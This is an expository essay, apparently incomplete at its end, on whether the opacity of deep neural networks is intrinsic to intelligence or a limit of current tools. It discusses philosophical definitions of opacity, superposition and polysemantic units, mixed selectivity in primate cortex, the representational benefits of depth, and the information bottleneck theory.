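# Is the opacity of deep learning intrinsic to intelligence, or a limit of current tools?

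## What is opaque, to whom, and what the question asks

In deep learning, engineers build software by fitting a large adjustable function, called a neural network, to examples instead of writing rules for it to follow. Most systems that now translate, recognise faces and write computer code are built this way. Even the people who built a network usually cannot say, in terms they understand, why it gives one answer and not another. Researchers call this opacity, and they call an opaque system a black box. They disagree about the cause. Some think opacity is intrinsic to intelligence, so that any system capable enough to be worth explaining will be hard to explain. Others attribute it to the limits of current methods, and expect better tools or different ways of training to remove it.

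### Inside a network

A network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit computes one number, its activation. The unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z), which keeps a positive total z and turns a negative one into zero. The first layer holds the input (the pixels of a photograph, say) and the last holds the output. The layers in between are hidden layers, and a network with several of them is deep.

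A very small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive or, and a network of this kind cannot compute it without a hidden layer. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, use it to introduce deep learning to philosophers of physics. Two hidden units are enough:

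h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂); h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1); y = h₁ − 2h₂

If both inputs are 0, the hidden units and the output are 0. If one input is 1, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. If both are 1, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The network has nine adjustable numbers (six weights and three biases, two of which are zero), and anyone who looks at them for a minute can describe in one sentence how the network works. The first hidden unit counts the ones, the second is active only when there are two, and the output cancels the count in that case.

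Training sets the nine numbers automatically, starting from random values. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on a batch of examples are from the desired ones. Calculus then gives the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The procedure, called gradient descent, moves every weight a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then repeats with the next batch. Each step replaces θ with θ − εg, where θ is all the weights and biases, g is the gradient and ε is the step size. Nobody decides at any point what a hidden unit should represent.

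That hardly matters with nine numbers, but AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has over 60 million weights. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Aaron Bornstein, for Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, that understanding the network would take some understanding of all 60 million. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights.

Yet every one of those numbers is recorded, which makes the opacity of networks peculiar. Bornstein describes an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson of Sussex University evolved by automatic trial and error in 1996 to tell two audio tones apart. It worked almost perfectly, but stopped working when Thompson removed certain components that were not wired to the rest. These had affected the circuit through faint electromagnetic interference, so a complete wiring diagram would have left out the mechanism. The file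 of a network's weights has no such gap. Anyone who has it can rerun the computation, change the input, or delete a unit and watch the effect.

Rerunning a computation does not explain it, though. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce only a mountain of tape, in which you would still have to find the temperature and the turbulence. Different lists of weights can also describe the same function. Swapping the two hidden units in the example above, together with their connections, changes the list but not the function, and a layer of ten units allows 3,628,800 such orderings. Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "Pomeranian" wants to know which properties of the picture mattered, how they combined, and what change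 would have made the label "Shih Tzu". These answers follow from the weights, but somebody has to derive them in terms that a person can hold in mind.

### Where the suspicion came from

Before there were machines to try it on, Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed educating a machine roughly as one educates a child, and expected that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing suspected that this difference was linked to intelligence, since intelligent behaviour presumably departs from completely disciplined behaviour. But his remark is about what a teacher happens to know, and it does not rule out the teacher learning more by examining the machine afterwards.

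Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, went further in a 2017 interview with Will Knight for MIT Technology Review, tentatively suggesting that the ignorance might be permanent. Big Medium's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, a designer's commentary on Knight's article of the same title, reproduces the passage. Clune said it might be in the nature of intelligence that "only part of it is exposed to rational explanation", the rest being instinctual, subconscious or inscrutable. He compared AI with people, whose explanations of their own actions sound reasonable but are probably incomplete. Bornstein had suggested the year before that the obstacle perhaps lies in studying intelligence itself, because neuroscientists worry that they partly invent the patterns they see in brain images, and researchers who probe neural networks have the same worry. This evidence comes from only two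 cases, brains and the neural networks they inspired, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about an intelligence built differently.

The idea also appeals to people for reasons unrelated to evidence. Hillis (1988), writing about the hope that thought would emerge from large numbers of simple parts, observed that emergence is popular largely because it seems inscrutable, which lets people believe that thought has physical causes and still hold that no reductive explanation of it is possible. By contrast, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, treats intelligence as a natural phenomenon like any other, hard to understand so far, as much of biology once was. This view is reasonable only as a default, because some natural phenomena may have no explanation short enough for people to use.

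### Three relations under one word

Clune's "subconscious" and "inscrutable" describe different things, and the debate conflates both with a third. A system is *opaque to itself*, as "subconscious" suggests, if it cannot detect or report some of its own internal processes. It is *opaque to observers*, as "inscrutable" suggests, if the people who study it cannot say, in terms they understand, why it produces its outputs. The third is *information hiding*, in which one part of a system passes on results without exposing its workings to the other parts.

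Take a program that a bank uses to decide on loans. One module scores the applicant and a second writes the letter. The scoring module hands over a single number, and the letter-writing module has no access to the calculation behind it, so there is information hiding. But the programmers can read both modules, and if the program also keeps a log of every step and prints it on request, then it is opaque neither to observers nor to itself. Now delete the log and merge the modules, so that every line of code can read every variable. No part hides anything from another, the programmers can still follow it all, and the program has no record of its own steps to report. It is opaque only to itself. Finally, put the log back and replace the readable scoring rules with fifty million machine-generated ones, each depending on thousands of others and all of them open to every part of the program. The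 program can print each step it took, and no human being can say why it turned the applicant down. (Whether the log would also have to record its own writing is a real puzzle, which comes up again with the question of complete self-knowledge.)

An argument for one of these relations therefore does not support another unless it shows how the two are linked. This matters when comparing people with networks. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all, by coincidence, had bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses the condition in Eric, who also has them. Mary cannot tell whether the eyebrows swayed her, and nobody watching her can be sure either, so she is opaque both to herself and to observers. In a network, every multiplication is explicit and open to inspection, however many there are. The limits of what people can report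 about themselves may be good evidence about opacity to oneself, but they are weaker evidence that a system would be opaque to someone with full access to its machinery.

### Opaque to which observer

Philosophers of science had begun to ask to whom a process is opaque before they turned to deep learning. Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. An undocumented program is opaque in this sense to a new employee, though a few weeks of reading may fix that. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process and even on the agent, since one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant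 elements, as with a simulation that has more steps than any group of people could check.

Boge and Grünke then ask what a more capable agent X could know, using the demon that Laplace imagined in 1814, an intelligence like the human one but vastly extended. The simulations at ATLAS, one of the particle detectors at CERN, can draw on about a million lines of code, and perhaps a hundred million after translation into machine instructions. No physicist will ever read all of that code, but the demon would be able to follow it because a written rule governs every step. Boge and Grünke conclude that even essential opacity is *contingent*, meaning that it depends on the kind of agent. They reserve the term *fundamental* opacity for processes whose relevant elements no agent of any nature could ever know in full. Their candidate is the velocity of an elementary particle in Bohmian versions of quantum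 theory, which is precise but which no conceivable experiment can reveal.

The three notions of opacity differ only in the times and agents they cover. A process is opaque to an agent X at time t if there is some relevant element that X does not know at t. It is essentially opaque to X if this holds at every t, and fundamentally opaque if it holds at every t for every X. The unknown element can vary, so even a fundamentally opaque process might have no single element that is unknown to everyone at all times.

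On this account, a trained network is not fundamentally opaque, because it is a program. Anyone who grants that some program is intelligent therefore cannot also hold that intelligence requires fundamental opacity. But opacity that is "contingent" in Boge and Grünke's sense could still be permanent for human beings, if only a demon could remove it. Conversely, opacity that is "essential" in Humphreys's sense need not be permanent. He allows that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now solve by brute computation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. This is possible because he defines opacity relative to a particular process as well as a particular agent, and people can sometimes reach the same result by a different process.

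### Opaque in what respect

A second distinction concerns what the observer fails to grasp. Boge, in later work that Søgaard discusses, separates opacity about *how* a network learns, meaning how training changes the function in response to data, from opacity about *what* it has learned. He holds that the second does not reduce to the first. Boge and Grünke describe a case that shows why the second kind matters to scientists. In 2014 Baldi and colleagues trained networks to distinguish simulated collisions involving a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson from background events with the same end products. Physicists normally give such classifiers quantities they have derived themselves, such as the reconstructed masses of intermediate particles. Deep networks with five hidden layers, given only the more or less raw measurements, outperformed shallow networks that also had the physicists' quantities.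 The deep networks had learned useful relations between the measurements, and the physicists benefited from these relations without knowing what they were. Boge and Grünke conclude that the gain in performance came with a loss of immediate insight.

Søgaard makes a similar distinction and asks what causes each kind of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a given output from a given input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its training data produced its parameters. He considers five properties that most deep networks share and that other writers have blamed for opacity: size; continuity (they compute with continuous quantities); nonlinearity; instrumentality (their internal parameters have no assigned meaning); and incrementality (they are trained batch by batch, in an order that affects the result). To test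 a property, he takes a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree, adds the property, and checks whether the model has become opaque.

Three of the suspected causes of opacity, continuous quantities, nonlinearity and instrumentality, don't make a model opaque by themselves. A decision tree that tests whether someone is taller than six feet and older than fifteen uses continuous quantities, and anybody can follow it. The ReLU is nonlinear, but so is an income tax with a threshold, which is easy to understand. Instrumentality is common in science, where variables are often combined, as when mass is multiplied by velocity to get momentum, and a small model with a few such compounds stays readable.

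Size produces inference-opacity. We can explain why a short film review counts as positive by saying that four favourable words outweigh two unfavourable ones. As reviews and vocabularies grow, such explanations become too long for anyone to hold in memory, even if the model only adds up the evidence word by word. Incrementality produces training-opacity, at least when different orders of the data could lead to different models. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if thousands of examples have adjusted each parameter in an order that nobody recorded.

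Training-opacity matters less to the question of intelligence than one might expect. Søgaard points out that a random draw of weights has a tiny but nonzero probability of producing exactly the same network as long training. The two networks would be equally capable, and their operation would be equally hard to explain. An opaque training history therefore cannot be part of what makes a network intelligent, though in practice there may be no way to obtain an intelligent network without one.

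Søgaard's result about size is more consequential and less secure. He tests the properties one at a time and admits he can't prove that size is the only source of inference-opacity. He offers as a bold empirical hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. The phrase "upon inspection" in his definition also sets a low bar for opacity, since an expert who can't understand a network by inspecting it may understand it after a year of experiments. A network may also have more parameters than its behaviour requires. Søgaard mentions work in which researchers trained much smaller models to reproduce what large ones do. If opacity comes from size, we need to find out how large a model must be to be intelligent, and whether a shorter description of the same behaviour exists.

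Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object to ranking systems by how opaque they are. They argue that computer scientists treat decision trees as transparent and deep networks as opaque because their aim is to check the internal functioning of software. Researchers who model human vision find deep networks more transparent than rule-based models, because a network shows how something built a little like a brain could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease will find the tree and the network equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism. Facchini and Termine therefore distinguish two kinds of opacity, both of which the physicists faced with their Higgs classifier. *Access opacity* means that people cannot get at the elements that explain how the system works, and *link opacity* means that they can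 learn too little from it about the phenomenon it models.

They are right that opacity is a relation, and Humphreys had already included the agent in his definition. But a relation can hold necessarily. Whether a wall is too high to jump depends on the jumper, yet some walls are too high for any human. Given their criticism, anyone who calls opacity unavoidable should first name the observer and the purpose. In the dispute about intelligence, the natural observer is a human expert, or a team of experts, with access to every weight, the best tools anyone could make and no deadline. The purpose is to explain why the system produces its outputs. This excludes opacity that comes from trade secrets or a user's lack of training, since both have obvious remedies. It also excludes the question of whether people can safely rely on a system they do not understand, because the answer has no bearing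 on whether opacity is necessary. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers sometimes can, provided that other methods independently check the results.

### The claims and the test

The *intrinsic claim* is that intelligence cannot exist without opacity of some stated kind. The strong form is that whatever makes a system intelligent also makes it opaque, so any gain in openness means some loss of ability. The weak form is that, past some level of ability, people will be unable to explain part of what any system does, whatever tools they use. Clune's remark takes the weak form. In a thesis, Schoeman makes an intrinsic claim about opacity to oneself, arguing that a mind can have a self only if its workings are hidden from it.

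The *contingent claim* is that deep learning is opaque because of current tools, training methods or designs. Its weak form is that much of the opacity of today's networks can be removed without any loss of intelligence. Its strong form is that all of it can be, so that for any ability there could be a system that has it and that people can explain.

The two weak forms are compatible, since someone can believe both that researchers will explain most of what networks do and that they will never finish. Much of the dispute is between people who would agree if each knew which form the other meant. The strong forms cannot both be true. A single clear case in which transparency requires no sacrifice would refute the strong intrinsic claim. The strong contingent claim would be refuted by a proof that a certain ability never comes with an explanation people could use. This is roughly the worry behind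 von Neumann's conjecture that the simplest description of a complicated enough object may be the object itself.

So the question for each mechanism that supposedly makes opacity necessary is whether a network always loses the capability when its opacity is removed. If one readable network performs worse than an opaque one, the reason may be that opacity helps performance, or that the readable network's builders had less practice, data or computing power. A pattern of such failures across many designs and tasks would be better evidence, and a proof would be better still.

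Researchers can remove opacity to observers in two ways, which call for different evidence. They can explain an existing network, which leaves its ability unchanged, but they have to show that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes, and short enough to be useful. Or they can build a different network whose workings are readable from the start, in which case ability may well drop and they have to measure by how much. To remove information hiding, engineers would give the parts of a system access to each other's workings. To remove a system's opacity to itself, they would give it a usable record of its own states. In both cases they would need to check whether the system can still do what it did before.

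## Why single units in a network rarely have one meaning

Large networks usually can't be explained by finding out what each unit responds to, although this worked for the exclusive-or network with its two hidden units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes an early example, a unit in an image network that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language-model unit that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context, and argues that this need not be a failure of training. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) they are still pervasive in the most advanced models. If units mix meanings because mixing makes a network more capable, then the same property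 produces both the ability and the opacity, which would give the claim that opacity is intrinsic a concrete mechanism.

### Meanings as directions

A layer of ten units, each either on or off, can represent ten things if each unit stands for one thing, but 1,024 (2¹⁰) if each pattern across the units does. In the second scheme, called *distributed coding*, each unit takes part in many patterns, so learning that a particular unit is on rules out only half of the possibilities. A weakness of using on-off units this way is that when two things are present together, their patterns may merge into the pattern for a third.

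Activations in real networks are graded, which allows a more flexible scheme. The activations of a layer with m units are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. A feature, or property of the input, corresponds to a direction in this space, pictured as an arrow. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the point lies in that direction, and when several features are present, their arrows add up. A unit in the next layer can read a feature back by taking its usual weighted sum, with the coordinates of the feature's arrow as the weights. If that arrow and the arrow it is applied to both have length 1, the sum is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

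A unit has a single meaning if only one feature's arrow has any component along that unit's axis. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes two ways this can fail. In the first, the arrows are perpendicular to one another but tilted relative to the axes. With two features, two units and a tilt of 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features, but anyone who finds the angle can rotate the axes to match and read both features exactly. In the second, called *superposition*, there are more features than units. No rotation can separate all the features in this case, because m dimensions have room for only m perpendicular arrows, so some arrows must overlap.

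### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks on artificial data, so that they knew in advance what the features were. In one experiment the input x had five features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze them into two numbers and then rebuild the original five:

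h = Wx; x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the arrow for feature i, multiplying the point h by Wᵀ measures how far it lies along each arrow, and b is a list of biases. The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. When every feature was present in every input, the network stored the two most important features as perpendicular arrows and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

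The arrows of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so neighbours overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the rest by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, reading along the five arrows in turn gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, where the correct answer is 1 followed by four zeros. The ReLU removes the two negative errors. A bias of −0.31 removes the two positive errors but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Making the arrows about a fifth longer and the bias −0.45 restores that reading to 1 and still cancels all four errors. However, the bias also makes any feature below about 31 per cent of full strength read as zero.

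The scheme breaks down when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both fully present, their arrows add up to one that points along feature 2, so the network's output indicates feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3. If all five are equally strong, the arrows cancel and no feature can be read. Sparsity matters because it makes such overlaps rare. When each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, two or more occur together in only about 8 per cent of inputs. If each were present half the time, the figure would be 81 per cent.

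Elhage and colleagues describe the loss as a balance between the benefit of storing a feature and the interference it causes. With five equally important features and only two dimensions, a network can store two features and drop three, or store all five as directions in a pentagon. Summed over the five inputs that each contain a single feature at full strength, dropping three features gives a squared error of 3. In a linear network, the squared overlaps in the pentagon add up to 1.5 for each feature, or 7.5 in all, so dropping three is better. With a ReLU, only positive overlaps count, and the pentagon's total falls to about 0.95 even without a bias, so storing all five is better.

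### Why there is so much room

In two dimensions the overlaps are large, but they shrink quickly as dimensions are added. Two arrows picked at random in m dimensions have a typical overlap of about 1/√m, because the positive and negative products from the m coordinates mostly cancel. The probability that an overlap exceeds some tolerance ε, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−mε²/2), which falls exponentially as m grows. Since N arrows form fewer than N²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs that exceed the tolerance is less than N²e^(−mε²/2). For any N up to e^(mε²/4), this expected number is less than 1, so some choice of N arrows has no such pair.

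The number of nearly perpendicular arrows that can fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. For a tolerance of 0.1, which keeps every angle within six degrees of a right angle, the formula guarantees about 22,000 arrows in 4,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 8,000. A network can use only a small fraction of them at once, because the small errors from many active features add up.

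Networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden units to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. The straightforward method uses two units per input, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 units would handle only 20 inputs. When the inputs were almost always zero, the network learned a useful approximation in which every unit was highly polysemantic. They hypothesize that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which each unit represents one feature, but say it is very unclear how much of the toy behaviour carries over.

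### What clean units cannot compute

Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has units. Neuroscientists separately argue that having single neurons respond to combinations of variables lets a brain compute things it otherwise could not. The standard example is exclusive or.

Let a and b each be 0 or 1, with one unit coding a and another coding b. Suppose a readout unit should fire only when a and b differ, and that it fires when w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold t. It must not fire when both are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must fire when only one is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the readout also fires when both are 1, and no choice of weights works. Adding a third unit that codes the product ab solves the problem, because the weighted sum a + b − 2ab is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. In the small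 network described earlier, the hidden unit h₂ served as this third unit.

The mixing has to be nonlinear, meaning that the unit's response to a depends on b. A unit that coded a + b would not have helped, since the readout can already form sums. The four cases are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The third unit lifts one corner out of the square's plane, and another plane can then separate any group of corners from the rest.

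Neurons that respond to combinations like this have *mixed selectivity*. The best-known evidence that animals depend on them is a 2013 analysis of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both and their order. After a delay, they either judged whether a new sequence matched (recognition) or were shown three objects and had to look at the original two in the right order (recall). Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

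There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into two groups. The researchers estimated how many of these a linear readout of the neurons could perform, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality of the activity. The dimensionality rose to the maximum of 24 as they included more neurons. (Beyond the 237 recorded, they added artificial neurons resampled from the real ones.) For simulated neurons that each coded only one aspect of the task, the dimensionality stayed below 8.

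The researchers then compared correct and error trials in the recall task, the only task with enough errors to analyze. Dimensionality was close to the task's maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder could identify both objects just as well on error trials, so the monkeys had still encoded them. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but was no longer significant when they subtracted the nonlinear part instead.

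This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing goes with correct performance, but it does not show that losing the mixing caused the mistakes, because something else, such as activity unrelated to the task, may have disturbed both the mixing and the choice. Later work points the same way but is not conclusive. In mice that had to combine two cues to decide which way to turn, neurons in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86 per cent less information about the combination on error trials, according to *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions*. However, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both regions. The argument from exclusive or also assumes a linear readout, whereas real neurons may do more than add their inputs. *Nonlinear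 mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* partly addresses this problem by showing analytically that mixed codes make information more reliable and efficient even without that assumption.

The more serious difficulty for the question of opacity is that mixed selectivity and polysemanticity are easy to confuse. A unit that codes ab has a clear meaning, "both", yet *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* treats the two terms as synonyms. Superposition packs many features into few dimensions, while nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over many, and the exclusive-or argument supports only nonlinear mixing. A brain could get its 24 dimensions from 24 kinds of neuron, each responding to a single condition and easy to label. The researchers checked for this in the monkeys and ruled it out. Such a code would soon need too many neurons, because 20 yes-or-no variables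 have more than a million combinations. So computing with combinations requires units that respond to combinations, and those units become hard to interpret when there are too few of them to give each combination its own.

### Does a wider network mix less?

If scarcity causes the mixing, adding units ought to reduce it. Larger language models make better predictions, and Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition helps explain how their loss falls with size. They used a version of the toy network with up to 10,240 features, and controlled the amount of superposition by adding a term to the training rule that either shrank the arrows or pushed them towards length 1. With little superposition, the network stored the most frequent features and ignored the rest, and its loss followed a power law in the width m only if the feature frequencies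 also followed a power law. With strong superposition, it stored all the features, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m over a wide range of frequency distributions, because typical overlaps between arrows are about 1/√m and the error depends on their square. At the same width, networks with more superposition also had lower losses.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model has an output vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The mean squared overlap of these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

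The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show that language models need superposition. More than 50,000 tokens cannot all have perpendicular vectors in a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. The toy network leaves out the layers that do most of a language model's processing, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved it rigorously. They also mention a rival model that predicts the same 1/m from averaging over noisy parameters, although they think it applies mainly to networks with capacity to spare. Overlap makes a network hard to interpret when we don't already know what its vectors stand for. The output vectors in their example overlap heavily but are easy to interpret, because each belongs to a known token.

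Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, directly tested the effect of extra width in a toy network with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. At every width they plotted, the network stored more features than it had dimensions. At first, widening the network increased the number of features per dimension, because the new dimensions went to features that had previously been left out. This crowding peaked at about the width where the network represented every feature. Beyond that width, adding dimensions reduced the crowding, and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width.

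This critical width grows as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. In the example, E log(n/E) is about 265. The true value may differ by a constant factor, but it is far below the 10,000 units needed to give every feature its own. Guo and colleagues also found that the critical width is larger when some features are more common than others. Features of language vary enormously in frequency, so a wider language model may well use its new dimensions for increasingly rare features and leave the common ones as entangled as before. Adding width alone is therefore an unreliable way to separate features, at least until the network has no more useful features to learn.

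### Cost, and what cost leaves over

For a fixed number of units, a network that mixes features can represent more of them, and in the toy experiments it had a lower loss. Elhage and colleagues could remove this mixing, called superposition, from their toy networks by penalising activation, but the loss rose. They expect the increase to be large in language models, which know about people who presumably turn up less than once in a million tokens, including several of the paper's own authors. Avoiding superposition by adding units would require many more weights. In an ordinary network, a layer that connects m units to m others has m² weights, so ten times as many units means a hundred times as many weights.

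But how much computation it takes to give each meaning its own unit depends on the network's design. Elhage and colleagues point out that the real constraint is computation, and that ordinary networks compute every unit, active or not. If a network computed only its active units, engineers could split a unit with three unrelated meanings into three separate units without adding computation, and the interference would disappear. Mixture-of-experts networks partly do this, because they run only a few blocks of units for each input. Mixing meanings also hurts performance. As superposition formed in the toy networks, they became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. Such a compromise seems unlikely to be essential to intelligence.

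People can read a mixed code without first splitting it up. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys that had to pick out the relevant one of several noisy signals and make a choice. The researchers could not make sense of the neurons' responses one by one, but they could once they described the whole population as a single dynamical process. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a decision signal in monkeys that compared numbers. The signal was confined to a few dimensions and was the same whichever numbers were involved, and the decision could be read from it even for new pairs of numbers. These are simple laboratory tasks and a language model does vastly more, but they show that people can understand a system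 even when they can't interpret its units individually.

For artificial networks, the corresponding step is to find the directions in the activations that represent features. Since each input activates few features, this is a known kind of mathematical problem. Researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which learn more features from the activations than the network has units. Finding these directions would remove the part of the network's opacity that comes from examining single units instead. The search may take a lot of computation, as Elhage and colleagues warned, and nobody knows beforehand how many features to look for.

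Even a perfect search for features might leave two obstacles. First, a complete list of clean features could run to many millions, and knowing what each one means would not tell us how they combine to produce an answer. Second, some features may not match any concept people have. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. If it relies on a chemical structure that chemists have never noticed, that feature could have a unit all to itself, and the unit would still puzzle anyone who looked at it until chemists discovered the structure.

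## Depth in artificial networks and layers in the brain

A deep network combines features in stages, each using only the output of the stage below. If intelligence needs many stages, and every stage obscures or discards part of its input, depth could make opacity unavoidable even when each feature has a clear meaning. The brain also has layers, and nobody can fully explain it either, so some people suspect that opacity is unavoidable in both.

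### What depth buys

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, measured the benefit of depth with a function that is easy to draw. The tent map takes a number x between 0 and 1. It doubles x if x is at most ½, and otherwise doubles the distance from x to 1, so its graph climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 and comes straight down again. Three ReLU units compute it:

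u₁ = max(0, x); u₂ = max(0, x − ½); t = max(0, 2u₁ − 4u₂)

Feeding the output back in as a new input doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph. Each old piece runs through the whole range between 0 and 1, so the second pass turns it into a complete tent with two pieces of its own. Two passes give four pieces, three give eight, and ten give 1,024. A deep network can make ten passes with thirty units, by stacking ten copies of the original three.

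A network with one hidden layer needs far more units to produce the same line. Each ReLU unit bends at a single point, and the output is a weighted sum of the units, so m units can bend the graph in at most m places. A line with 1,024 straight pieces has 1,023 bends and therefore needs at least 1,023 units. The deep network needs fewer because each pass doubles the number of pieces, whereas each unit added to a single hidden layer adds at most one. With twenty passes, the deep network needs sixty units and the shallow one more than a million.

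A much smaller shallow network doesn't come close to matching the stacked units. If 1,024 equally spaced points along the line are labeled 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the thirty stacked units label every point correctly. A single hidden layer of 100 units mislabels at least 461 points, which is little better than guessing. It produces at most 101 straight pieces, and each piece crosses the halfway mark at most once, so its answer changes at most 101 times, while the task requires 1,023 changes. Telgarsky proved more generally that, for any fixed number of layers, a network mislabels at least one point in six unless its number of units grows exponentially with the number of passes.

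Telgarsky cites a similar, earlier result about circuits. In 1986, Johan Håstad proved that shallow circuits of "and" and "or" gates need exponentially many gates to compute whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, which is exclusive or extended to many inputs. A deep circuit can go through the inputs one at a time, keeping a single running answer that it flips for each 1. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) treats the two results as counterparts.

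Few practical tasks resemble the tent function, though. After ten passes its slope is 1,024, so changing the input by a thousandth can swing the output from 0 to 1. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) partly answers this objection with much less jagged functions of many inputs, for which three-layer networks need exponentially fewer units than two-layer ones. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, such theorems don't show that every practical task has this structure, or that training will find a compact deep solution where one exists. Nobody has proved that intelligence needs depth, though the success of deep networks makes it a reasonable guess.

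Even if the guess is right, depth need not bring opacity. The stacked network doubles and folds its input ten times, which is easy to follow. By Søgaard's test of adding one property at a time, depth would not be the source of opacity, just as nonlinearity was not. Depth does change the kind of explanation an observer has to give. Each unit in the single-layer version accounts for one bend in the graph, but the first fold in the stacked version affects all 1,024 pieces, so explaining what an early unit contributes to the output requires describing the layers above it. This is manageable when every layer performs the same operation, but in a trained network each layer usually does something different, with thousands of units, and the explanation may have to cover all of them.

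### Whether the stages must lose information

The tent map discards information at every pass. It sends both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6, and after ten passes about a thousand different inputs share each output. An influential theory holds that successful networks must discard information too. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, described training in terms of mutual information, I(X;T), the average number of bits that a layer's activations T reveal about the input X. They argued that each layer approaches a compromise, called the *information bottleneck*, between keeping I(X;T) small, so that little of the input remains, and keeping I(T;Y) large, so that what remains predicts the desired output Y. Formally, this compromise minimises I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where β sets the weight given to predictive information.

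Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested a small network that gave a yes-or-no answer based on 12 yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 4,096 possible patterns, which carry 12 bits of information if all are equally likely. The answer carries at most one bit, so a good network could discard most of the information in its input. They reported that the layers gained information about the input and the answer in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. They attributed the network's success on new examples to compression, which they thought was caused by the randomness of training on small batches. They also considered it practically meaningless to interpret a single neuron.

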